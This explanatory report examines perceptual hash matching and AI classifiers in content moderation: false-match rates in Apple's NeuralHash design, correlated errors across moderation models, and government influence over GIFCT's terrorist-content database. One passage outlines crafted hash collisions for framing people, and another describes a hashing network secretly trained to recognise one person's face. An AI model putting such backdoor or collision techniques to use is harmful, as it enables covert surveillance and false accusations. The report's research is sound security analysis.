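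Such a threshold also needs a low rate of false matches. Amazon's loosely set scan of web images may have wrongly matched as many as 1 in 1,800 items. At that rate, the same library would contain about 56 false matches, and an innocent customer would almost certainly exceed the threshold. Apple's measured rate was thousands of times lower. However, Canetti and colleagues cite work by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel that found relatively high collision rates among hashes for scanning on phones, which may cast doubt on Apple's claim.

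Apple's second test, on about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, produced no false matches. With a sample that size, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 167,000 (at 95% confidence), six times what Apple assumed. Even at that rate, a library of a million such pictures would have only about a 2.6 in a trillion chance of reaching 30 false matches. A moderate error in the rate therefore matters much less than whether false matches are independent, as this calculation assumes.

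That assumption is doubtful because people take many nearly identical photographs. If one picture in a burst of 40 falsely matches an entry, the others may match it too. In the worst case, the library of 100,000 photographs consists of 2,500 such bursts, and each burst either matches as a whole or not at all. Every photograph still has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, but the chance of passing the threshold is now

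1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)²⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.25%,

or 1 in 400. If only one account in 10,000 had a library like this, the system would still wrongly flag about 25 accounts out of 100 million. Apple's promise would allow 0.0001.

Shots in a real burst vary more than that, which would prevent many of the extra matches. A system can also reduce the problem by counting 40 matches to the same entry as one. Apple's reviewers would probably have cleared most of these customers anyway, but only by looking at their private photos.

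### Deliberate false matches

Somebody who can make one harmless picture match the list can make 30, and then the calculation offers no protection. Struppek and colleagues showed that this was practical. They used the hashes of 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the list of abuse images, and made small changes to 10,000 unrelated photographs. About 90% of the altered photographs then had exactly the same hash as one of the dogs. Most had patches of colour, sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable. The researchers also found that fairly simple edits could change a picture's hash, so an offender could hide a listed image.

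Struppek and colleagues warn that attackers could use false matches to frame innocent people or overwhelm the system with alarms. A government could spread altered political pictures and use the resulting matches to identify the people who saved them. An attacker would need to know a hash on the list. Apple encrypted its copy of the list, but the researchers point out that governments might have access to the hashes.

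The experiments tested only NeuralHash. To get someone reported under Apple's full design, an attacker would also have had to fool the second hash on Apple's servers and a human reviewer. The results show that the design's security would have depended on these last two checks, which a company that acts automatically on a match does not have. They do not show that Apple's system would have accused innocent people.

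Exact cryptographic hashes would avoid the problem, because an attacker cannot realistically produce a false match. Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues (2023) chose them for this reason in a design at Google, described in *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting*. But like any exact matching, their system would miss recompressed copies. They regard it as an open research problem to build a perceptual hash that resists such attacks without human checks or secrets kept on a server.

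### A second purpose inside the hash

A list containing only the intended images does not prevent misuse if somebody has tampered with the hashing algorithm. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who supplies the algorithm to messaging services, perhaps under a government mandate. They trained a network to recognise copies of known images and, secretly, the face of one chosen person. It identified that person 67% of the time in photographs it had not seen before, and found copies as well as an ordinary network did.

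The hidden function is hard to discover by testing, because the network recognises only the target's face. The attacker can activate it by adding one illegal-looking image to the list. Two child safety organisations could accept such an image in good faith, so Apple's two-jurisdiction rule might not stop the attack. The 30-match threshold wouldn't help much either, since many people have hundreds of photos of themselves on their phones.

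Apple's reviewers would have seen that the matching pictures were ordinary portraits, and the second hash would probably have rejected them earlier. Jain and colleagues assume instead that the attacker can see the pictures the system flags, as might happen if a law required companies to send matches straight to an authority. Their experiment used a different network from Apple's, and they don't suggest that NeuralHash had a hidden purpose.

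PDQ is less exposed to this attack because its formula is public and it has no training step in which someone could secretly teach it to recognize a face. The risk would grow if companies that share a list replaced PDQ with an embedding like the one TikTok uses internally, because members could inspect every entry on the list and still not know everything the network had learned to match.

### Why Apple withdrew

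Researchers at Princeton had built a similar system shortly before Apple's announcement. They recall concluding that the technology worked but that foreign governments could misuse it for surveillance and censorship (Kulshrestha, Mayer and Scheffler, 2022, *Comment of Princeton University Researchers on Advancing Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*). According to Scheffler and Mayer (2023), some people welcomed the two designs as a breakthrough, while civil society groups feared that companies would soon have to search for other kinds of content.

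Fortune (2021) reported when Apple postponed the launch that its offer of an outside auditor had not satisfied privacy advocates such as EFF, who argued that the approach itself undermined encryption. When Apple cancelled the plan, it said that children could be protected "without companies combing through personal data" (quoted by Gizmodo).

Apple gave fuller reasons in a 2023 letter to a child safety group. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that the company could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users" (TidBITS, *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023). He warned of new openings for data thieves and of bulk surveillance, and thought that scanning for one type of content would create a desire to search encrypted messages too (quoted in IAPP, *Apple details CSAM scanning halt*,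 2023). The two-jurisdiction rule and the audits could show whether Apple was following its own rules, but they could not stop a government from demanding different ones, which was the danger Neuenschwander emphasised.

Apple put its effort into Communication Safety instead, a feature that warns children when they receive or are about to send pictures containing nudity. The feature sends Apple no reports and runs only on children's accounts. It may help a child whom an adult is grooming. Survivors whose pictures are in other people's online storage lost the most from the cancellation, because Communication Safety does nothing for them.

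### What the public could verify

Operators have good reasons to hide their lists. Offenders could use an open list to find out which of their pictures it covers. Perceptual hashes also reveal more than companies often assume. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) reports that every commonly used type of perceptual hash was vulnerable to an attack that recovers information about the original picture, although the quality of the results can vary. The paper concludes that services should treat these hashes almost as carefully as the pictures.

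This is a particular concern for services that hold hashes of victims' intimate pictures. The paper proposes an encrypted comparison in which a platform learns only the hashes that match pictures it already stores. But Kulshrestha and colleagues point out that systems like this are harder to supervise because they deliberately limit what each party can see. An outsider is even less likely to notice a mistaken entry.

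In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, the Princeton group (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) designed three cryptographic additions to systems like Apple's, intended to let the public check some facts about the hash list while keeping the list itself secret.

With the first, outside groups certify that they approve the list. Anyone can then check, without seeing the list's contents, that the system uses a list these groups have endorsed. The proof does not show how carefully the groups reviewed it. A mistaken entry could remain if they inspected only a sample or copied one another's judgement.

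The second lets the operator prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. A news agency could ask about a famous war photograph, or a protest group about its poster. If such a proof had been available for Meta's banks, somebody could have asked about the Colombian police cartoon, but only if they had suspected a problem before Meta removed it. Nobody can ask about every lawful picture, so the proof is most useful for well-known images that a government might want to suppress.

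The third ensures that users eventually learn about false matches involving their own pictures. Without that notification, they couldn't contest the accusation. But notification doesn't prevent false matches, and it can't reopen an account by itself.

Scheffler and colleagues describe the methods as practical and efficient, but accept that technology alone cannot settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. They published research code for adding the proofs to Apple's design. The code last changed in December 2022, the month Apple cancelled the plan, according to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

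Thomas and colleagues describe a design that would give more power to the person whose file matches. The organisation that supplies an entry signs it, and the user's device receives proof of who signed it and that the same entry applies on every other device. The user can show this proof to anyone, including a judge or journalist. The system blocks a matching file or displays a warning, but does not automatically report the match to the authorities. A mistaken entry could still block a harmless file for everyone, but the first person affected could prove publicly that the entry existed and which organisation was responsible for it. Thomas and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should adopt their design.

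## When platforms use the same AI models: do they make the same mistakes?

So far, mistakes have spread because one company passed an entry or a signal to another. Platforms that share no list can still remove the same harmless post if they run the same classifier, or classifiers trained on similar data. Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture". It exposes users to correlated errors, which are mistakes that different systems tend to make on the same items.

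### Five platforms and one harmless post

Suppose somebody uploads a harmless post to five platforms, each of which wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts. If the errors are independent, the chance of losing the post everywhere is

0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion. If all five platforms run the same model with the same settings, their errors coincide and the chance is 1%.

Real systems probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose no classifier ever flags 98% of harmless posts, while each classifier flags half of the remaining 2%, independently of the others. Each platform's error rate is still 1%, but the chance that all five remove a given harmless post is now 0.02 × 0.5⁵, or 1 in 1,600. For a million harmless posts, the three cases look like this:

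| Errors | Posts removed by at least one platform | Posts removed by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49,010 | 0.0001 |
| Concentrated on difficult posts | 19,375 | 625 |
| Identical | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The platforms make 50,000 wrongful removals in every case. Correlation concentrates these removals on fewer posts and, if the difficult posts come mostly from one community, on fewer people. It also makes mistakes harder to notice, because a user who has lost a post on all five platforms can't point to another that left it up.

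In the second case, any two classifiers disagree on half of the difficult posts, but all five remove the same post about six million times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Frequent disagreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a user's post won't be removed from every platform.

### Experiments outside moderation

The theory began with a model of hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, yet both would hire better people on average if both used the less accurate evaluators.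 This is because the second firm to choose from a shared ranking has to take the next name on a list with the same errors, whereas its own evaluator would give it an independent ranking.

This result depends on firms competing for the same people, and platforms don't compete over which posts to keep. Even for hiring, researchers disagree about the size of the harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related model and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that model. But the value of a fresh opinion also applies to moderation, because a second review helps only if it can reach a different answer.

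*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure that suits moderation better: the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that these shared failures are no more common than independent errors would produce. In the table above, the ratio is 6.25 million for the difficult posts and 100 million for identical errors.

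Bommasani and colleagues tested the measure on data such as German credit records and US census responses. They trained models for different tasks either on the same records or on separate samples from the same source. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Average accuracy was almost identical in both groups, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference.

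Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects on how many failures models had in common. On celebrity photographs, models trained from scratch shared more failures than models built on the same foundation model. On text, failures overlapped most when developers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. Only one of the four text tasks used hate speech data, and the others used material such as film reviews and news articles, so the experiment did not test several moderation systems on the same post.

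Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models, but none of their tests concerned moderation. They used answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

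Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models also did so, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

These percentages are of little direct use for moderation. A classifier that can only keep or remove a harmless post can be wrong only by removing it, so two classifiers that both get it wrong always agree. The useful figure is how often a second classifier is wrong when the first one is.

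Kim and colleagues' third test comes closer to this. Twenty models scored 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, and their deviations from human scores were strongly correlated. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that used different models and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have got none. The 20% isn't an error rate, because some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable.

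Correlated errors also limit what a platform can gain from having several models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found a similar problem in medicine, where many high-risk errors by groups of three models were unanimous.

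### Tests of moderation systems

Even nearly identical classifiers can make different moderation decisions. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained language models to detect toxic text, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. The models were about equally accurate, but the decision on around 30% of the texts depended on the seed. The models sometimes disagreed even when human annotators were unanimous.

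Platforms that train their own classifiers are therefore unlikely to share every mistake, even if they use the same data, but platforms that download the same finished model and use the same threshold probably will. Gomez and colleagues used models much smaller than today's best, so the 30% may not apply to current systems.

Commercial systems differ widely too. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences about 125 groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The gap was larger for some political targets. Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored 0.94 with Mistral's service and 0.42 with OpenAI's.

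The systems also disagreed about positive sentences. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive statements about Ku Klux Klan members, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes count such high scores as false positives, but a platform that bans praise for hate groups would want these sentences flagged. For positive sentences without slurs, most systems averaged below 0.02, while Mistral's service and Perspective averaged about 0.1.

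Average scores show how strict a system is but not which posts it gets wrong. A strict system may wrongly flag everything a lenient one does, plus many other posts. To measure how much their errors overlap, researchers would have to count the harmless posts that two, three or all seven systems flag.

The clearest sign that these systems share a weakness is how they handle slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, on 300 social media posts, each judged by at least five people from the relevant community. Overall, the systems' agreement with the community's majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For an anti-Black slur, nearly all scored below 0,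 and the highest score was 0.04.

All the systems had the most trouble with language reclaimed in Black communities. Even if they flagged different posts, a user who writes this way on five platforms risks losing posts on all of them. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but it was a poor fit for the task because its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. The annotators also assumed that the writer belonged to the group when judging the posts, which a platform usually can't know.

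Dialect can lead to errors even when a text contains no slur. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, found that signs of a speaker's linguistic identity can change whether a model classifies a text as hateful, and that how often this happens varies between ethnicities. Larger models were more robust. However, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that the error pattern researchers found in classifiers from 2021 persists in current foundation models. A platform that replaces an old classifier with a modern language model may therefore keep making some of the same mistakes.

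There is less evidence for languages other than English. Fasching and Lelkes cite earlier research in which ChatGPT detected hate speech poorly in English and even worse in other languages. If several platforms rely on models that are weak in the same language, its speakers will face more errors on all of them, but that research doesn't show how often the models make the same errors.

The same model can also make different decisions when given different instructions. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) compares the decisions of models assigned different political personas. On one set of 688 texts, the largest model's agreement score averaged 0.56 between personas with the same ideology and 0.39 between personas with different ones. All the personas agreed on only 4% of the texts. On a larger set, the scores were 0.77 and 0.70, so the effect depends heavily on the material.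 A platform's written policy is more specific than a persona, but it too may change which mistakes a shared model makes.

### Which models platforms share

When many websites depend on the same hosted model, one unannounced change can alter decisions on all of them. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective's model changed without version numbers or disclosure. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will close on December 31, 2026, and that users will get no direct help moving to another system.

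Chance and Chang name OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard among the possible successors. OpenAI runs its service on its own computers, while platforms can download the other three. Llama Guard 3 sorts content into 14 types of hazard, using a public standard that researchers, companies and civil society groups developed. Platforms can also buy classifiers from suppliers such as Thorn, a child safety non-profit, and the company Hive.

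OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents another downloadable model. Platforms give it their own written policy along with the content to classify. Discord helped test the model, and ROOST, a non-profit that distributes free safety software, worked with OpenAI on the release. ROOST's *A New Milestone for Open Source Safety Infrastructure and Transparency* calls it a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw or roll back. This protects platforms from a sudden closure like Perspective's, but it also means that a flaw stays in every downloaded copy until whoever runs that copy replaces it.

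Separate policies should reduce shared mistakes, but platforms may share policies too. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for gpt-oss-safeguard. A small company without a policy team has good reason to use them, and companies that use the same model with the same policy are more likely to make the same mistakes.

ROOST also promotes other companies' models. Its *Coop for Kyodo* mentions that safety models from Roblox and a Mistral classifier for text and images have joined ROOST's collection. But some shared moderation software contains no shared model. ROOST's rules engine, Osprey, which Discord built, applies rules that people write. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use it, according to ROOST's *Safety for Everyone*. ROOST told a software conference that Bluesky's first set of automated rules led to more than 100,000 enforcement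 actions a day. Discord's rules can be completely different from Bluesky's.

ROOST's reach is a poor measure of monoculture. Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* says that the platforms in this ecosystem of shared tools have more than 360 million users, but that figure doesn't show how many of them have their posts checked by the same AI model. Outsiders can't calculate that number because no public register lists which platforms use which models for which decisions.

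### When mistakes train the next classifier

Shared lists and AI models can also reinforce each other's errors. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless picture and a company adds it to the shared list, a later classifier that learns from that entry can flag similar harmless pictures. Companies can then add those to the list as well.

Let r be the average number of further mistaken entries that each one causes. The original entry leads to r more, those lead to r² more, and so on. If r is below 1, the total including the original is

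1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

Each original mistake eventually becomes two entries if r is 0.5, and ten if r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the number keeps growing until somebody intervenes or the classifiers run out of similar material.

Human review can stop errors from multiplying. Suppose one mistaken entry in the training data causes the next classifier to flag 40 extra harmless items, and companies select 5% of them for the shared list. Without review, r is 40 × 0.05 = 2, and the errors multiply. If reviewers reject 70% of the selected items, r falls to 0.6, and each original mistake leads to a total of 2.5 mistaken entries, including itself. A second AI model trained on the same list would probably reject fewer of the selected items than human reviewers would.

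To estimate r, researchers would need to know which entries began as classifier flags, which classifiers were trained on them, and how many later entries were mistaken. No consortium appears to publish this data. GIFCT's members have commented on only about 2% of its hashes, so their feedback couldn't show how many later entries were mistaken. For NCMEC's own list, r was probably very low in late 2023, since the audit found only 59 exceptions among more than half a million files.

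A company could measure part of the effect without revealing its list. It could train one classifier on all its listed material and another on the same material without some known mistakes, then compare their false positives on a new sample. The difference would show how many false positives the mistaken entries caused. The company would still need to know how many of those reached the shared list.

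Research on text generation suggests that such loops are a reasonable concern. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which language models produced less varied text after training on AI-generated material. Those studies don't measure wrongful removals, and a moderation system can also learn from corrections. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes plans to feed human reviewers' decisions back into Osprey. If those decisions include successful appeals, the loop could help correct mistakes as well as spread them.

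### One better model or several different ones

A shared model may still be the better choice if it makes far fewer mistakes. If all five platforms replaced their classifiers with one that wrongly removes only 0.1% of harmless posts, total wrongful removals among a million such posts would fall from 50,000 to 5,000. But all five would now make the same errors, so 1,000 posts would disappear everywhere, compared with 625 when separate classifiers tended to fail on the same difficult posts.

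That trade-off looks worthwhile for individual posts but less so for account closures, which a person should still approve, as with matches in Lantern.

Kim and colleagues found some support for choosing the best model. In their simulated job market, firms hired the best people when they all used recent models, even though those models shared more errors than randomly selected models did. Applicants who got jobs also liked them more when every firm used the same model, because those the model favoured received several offers and could choose. Moderation has no equivalent of this second benefit, because a user gains nothing from another person's removal.

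*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture makes it more likely that people are shut out everywhere. It finds a different objection stronger, that one algorithm provides less information than several. This objection applies well to moderation. A platform whose classifier flags a post for removal has a reason to look again if four other platforms' different classifiers would keep it, but if all five run the same model, their agreement adds no information to the first decision.

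### AI as a second check on matches

A language model could also reduce mistakes by checking a hash match before the platform acts on it. A model that processes images should easily distinguish a bee from a coffee mug. If it is also given the caption, it may recognise a news report that contains real propaganda. It might also have flagged that the Colombian police cartoon didn't belong in a bank for criminal organisations.

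The benefit could be large. In the earlier loose-threshold example, the system found 950 copies of listed pictures and wrongly matched 1,000 harmless ones. If a model rejected 90% of the false matches and 2% of the correct ones, 931 correct matches and 100 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 49% to 90%, but the system would miss 19 more copies.

Such a model is promising for checking false hash matches because it and the hashing system tend to fail for different reasons. Perceptual hashing confuses pictures with similar layouts, while a language model can analyse what they show. A model that checks another classifier's judgement is more likely to repeat its mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used language models to grade other models' answers, the graders overrated less accurate models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same ones.

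OpenAI already uses a two-step system, though it checks classifier flags rather than hash matches. In areas such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier selects content that may be relevant, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it against a detailed policy. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power, so a small platform might be able to run it on only a limited number of matches.

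OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on text that people had labelled. The model did better than the much larger gpt-5-thinking at applying several policies at once, but slightly worse on a public set of chatbot queries. OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. These tests didn't measure how many wrongful removals a second check would prevent. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes the model as text-only, so it could check a matched post's caption but not its picture.

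Better instructions alone may not enable a model to take context into account. When Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's instructions that reclaimed slurs didn't break the rules, the average probability it assigned to a post being a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. It flagged fewer harmless posts mainly because it had become more lenient. For two other models, longer definitions made the results worse.

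No published test seems to have measured how well a language model corrects hash-matching errors on a working platform. Yet Ofcom's draft guidance already allows for less human review of intimate-image matches when other technology verifies the content. A useful trial would give the model a random sample of a platform's matches, with their captions and surrounding posts, and compare its decisions with those of reviewers who hadn't seen them. It would count how many harmless posts the model correctly cleared and how many abusive ones it missed, with separate results for different languages and dialects.

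## Governments and the definition of terrorist content

A second AI model can check whether a post matches an entry on a shared list, but somebody still has to decide what belongs on the list. Governments have never agreed on a definition of terrorism, and some apply the word to their political opponents. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) recounts that technology executives hesitated in 2016 before building GIFCT's database because speech that deserved protection might end up in it. One technology officer feared that governments "would all come knocking" once they heard of it.

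### From a UN list to kinds of behaviour

The founding companies began with groups that the United Nations had already put under sanctions. GIFCT later widened the criteria in two steps.

| Period | What members could add |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | Images and videos made by groups on a UN sanctions list |
| From 2019 | Also recordings of an attack by the attacker or an accomplice, once GIFCT had declared an incident |
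| From 2021 | Also attackers' manifestos, groups' branded publications, and other content that fits a behavioural label |

GIFCT's accounts differ on which UN list it used at first. GIFCT (2021) names the Consolidated List, which combines all the UN's sanctions lists, while GIFCT's report for 2024 names the narrower list for Al-Qaida and ISIL. Either way, nearly all the early entries concerned al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and other groups the UN had designated as terrorist.

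The behavioural labels are older than the 2021 change, but until then a member could use the label for glorifying terrorism only when the content concerned a group on the UN list. In July 2021 the database held about 320,000 distinct photos and videos, and 93.3% of the hashed content fell under the UN list. Recordings of the attacks in Christchurch, Halle and Glendale made up the rest.

These criteria left out the writings of far-right attackers. Anders Breivik released a 1,518-page document before he killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. The Christchurch attacker named Breivik as an inspiration, and the man who killed 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso later in 2019 cited the Christchurch manifesto in his own. Members could share hashes of the Christchurch video but not of the three texts, because the writers belonged to no group on the UN list and the database did not accept PDFs.

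GIFCT had commissioned BSR, the organisation that later assessed Lantern, to examine GIFCT's effects on human rights. Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021), in *Human Rights Assessment*, traced the imbalance to the official lists kept by individual countries, the European Union and the UN, which contain a disproportionate number of Islamist groups. Some governments don't designate domestic groups at all. Political activists told BSR that they had faced restrictions for using certain terms or mentioning particular organisations in their posts.

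The assessment looked more at future risks than at past decisions, so its finding of bias concerns the criteria and the wider field and isn't a measured error rate. A large share of Islamist content doesn't prove bias, because Islamic State produced propaganda on an exceptional scale. But the original criteria would have excluded a far-right manifesto no matter how many people shared it.

A separate alert system had a similar imbalance. Tech Against Terrorism's *TCAP Report* (2022) describes a service that alerts companies to terrorist material on their sites. Its experts submitted 18,958 web addresses between December 2020 and November 2021, and 18,787 (about 99%) led to Islamist content.

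GIFCT accepted the criticism. *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (Rasmussen, 2021), written by its executive director, says that the review of the database's criteria was part of an effort to address the bias. It is hard to tell how far this has succeeded, because GIFCT publishes no breakdown by ideology. At the end of 2024, only about 200 of the database's hundreds of thousands of distinct items were texts, so admitting manifestos had added very little. The broader behavioural labels may have let in many more far-right images.

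### Official lists or company judgement

Suppose a country bans a separatist party that is not on the UN list, and a user posts a photograph of a party member's funeral, with flags and a portrait of the dead man. If the database uses the UN list, companies cannot add the photograph. If it uses the country's list, they can add almost anything the party publishes, including election posters. Under a behavioural rule, they can add the photograph only if a moderator sees glorification rather than mourning.

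An official list is useful because anyone can read it, a small company can apply it without a policy team, and a user can point out that a group isn't on it. But it also reflects the politics of the governments that compiled it. Allison-Hope and colleagues write that governments have wrongly designated political opponents, human rights defenders and environmental groups as terrorists. They were unsure whether adding a wider variety of groups to the lists would reduce the overall bias or harm more people.

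BSR recommended that GIFCT develop a common understanding of terrorist content based on behaviour rather than groups. It expected this to help small companies write their own rules and to help all companies resist overbroad government definitions. One drawback is that companies gain more discretion, especially over glorification, which covers about 70% of the database. Another is that an official who wants more content removed can try to change the common definition instead of persuading 44 companies.

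GIFCT's current criteria combine the two approaches. They don't follow any single government's list and are meant to cover severe content on which members strongly agree. GIFCT's *The Definitions and Legislation Project* tells companies that relying solely on government lists can be risky and that GIFCT doesn't advise members on which groups to ban.

A stricter rule could require both that an image show one of the listed behaviours and that it come from a group that at least two governments without close ties to each other had designated. Apple similarly wanted two child safety organisations in different countries to agree. The election poster would fail the behaviour test, and the funeral photograph would fail the designation test if only one country had banned the party. Images from lone attackers would also fail the designation test, so GIFCT would still need its separate rule for attack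 footage.

### American designations

A government can influence a shared database without access to it, by changing which groups companies regard as terrorist. The documented example is the UN list, which determined nearly everything in GIFCT's database for the first two years.

The United States has since widened its own lists. According to Stabile (2025), in *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate*, it designated several drug cartels and other criminal organisations as terrorist groups in February 2025, and Canada listed many of the same groups under American pressure. Stabile expected the list to grow because senior officials had threatened to use counterterrorism tools against civil rights activists and supposed supporters of "Antifa". In November 2025 the State Department announced terrorist designations for four groups in Germany, Italy and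 Greece that it linked to antifa.

American companies have strong reasons to act on these decisions. US law makes it a crime to knowingly give material support to a designated foreign terrorist organisation, and Meta's published rules on dangerous organisations refer to the American lists. A US designation can therefore change what a user in Mexico or Greece may post on Facebook.

An American designation doesn't create a new category in GIFCT's database, because the database's group label refers to the UN list. The designation could still influence what moderators list. A moderator who removes a cartel's execution video could list it as graphic violence, which might well be justified. A moderator could also list a protest group's poster as glorification, mainly because the American government calls the group terrorist. No public evidence shows that this has happened, or that GIFCT changed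 its criteria because of the designations. But only GIFCT and its members can look at the entries, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

### Informal requests

Governments also ask companies directly to remove content and apps. In October 2025, Facebook took down a group where people shared sightings of immigration agents in Chicago. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had contacted the company. Earlier that month, Apple had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting immigration agents' locations, after the department asked it to.

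Both cases involved informal influence on a single company, and there is no sign that either involved a shared list. But they suggest how such influence could spread. If a company removed an image after a call from an official and then listed it as a credible threat, other companies would see the label without knowing about the call.

BSR advised GIFCT never to let governments add hashes directly, and to check any content governments recommend against the criteria. The check matters more than the ban on direct access because governments have many other ways to reach companies, including police units that refer suspected terrorist content to platforms. GIFCT could also require members to mark entries that came from government tips. Other members could then review matches to those entries more carefully, and an auditor could compare their error rate with that of other entries.

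Participants in the Global Network Initiative's discussion in October 2025 proposed that operators of shared lists explain in their transparency reports when they accept or reject government requests. They were also concerned about requests for access to the databases, and about definitions so broad that a government could use a safety tool for repression.

### Seats on advisory bodies

Several governments advise GIFCT through its Independent Advisory Committee. GIFCT's *Governance* lists ten committee members from civil society, six from governments and two from intergovernmental bodies. The government members are from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The intergovernmental members are from the European Commission's department for home affairs and the UN's counterterrorism directorate.

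Government and intergovernmental members must be a minority on the committee, and the chair must come from outside government. Every participating government must also belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have promised to protect human rights online. The committee guides GIFCT's board on priorities but doesn't decide on individual hashes. There is no public evidence that a government has used its seat to get anything listed.

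In 2021, BSR heard concerns that some governments might use GIFCT to pressure companies into overly broad restrictions. It also heard complaints that no governments from outside the United States, Western Europe, Australasia and Japan took part. A committee drawn from a few allied countries may share assumptions about which groups are dangerous. Admitting governments with poor human rights records would make it more representative but could increase the risk of misuse.

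### Legal duties

A legal decision in one country has already helped to shape the database that companies use around the world. In 2019 GIFCT created a separate category for the Christchurch attack, partly because the material was spreading so fast and partly because New Zealand's authorities had declared the video and manifesto illegal. Few people would object to the result in this case.

Other duties are broader. Ofcom's planned rules would make matching against lists of known terrorist content a standard expectation in Britain. Since 2022, authorities in the European Union have been able to order a platform to remove terrorist content within an hour. An order applies only to the platform that receives it. But if that platform adds a hash of the content to a shared database, the database's members outside the EU may remove copies that no authority has ordered them to remove.

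The EU's Digital Services Act also gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in a type of illegal content. The Global Network Initiative gives the example of the Central Bank of Ireland, which can report fraudulent financial services. Platforms must deal with trusted flaggers' reports without undue delay, but they still decide whether to remove the content. A wrong or overly broad report can do more damage when it carries more weight, and these reports can also supply signals for shared lists.

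### Threats against companies that refuse or cooperate

GIFCT exists partly because of government pressure. After terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, European Union lawmakers threatened legislation if companies didn't adopt voluntary measures. Douek writes that this pressure led directly to GIFCT's creation. Companies that had been reluctant to build a joint database announced one by the end of 2016. This is strong evidence that governments influenced the decision to have a shared list, but not that they chose its entries.

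In the United States, pressure has more recently come from the opposite direction, most clearly in advertising. In July 2024 the House Judiciary Committee said that the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, in which advertisers set common standards for the content next to their ads, had probably broken competition law. X sued the alliance's parent organisation in August, and within days the parent shut the alliance down, saying the allegations had drained its resources.

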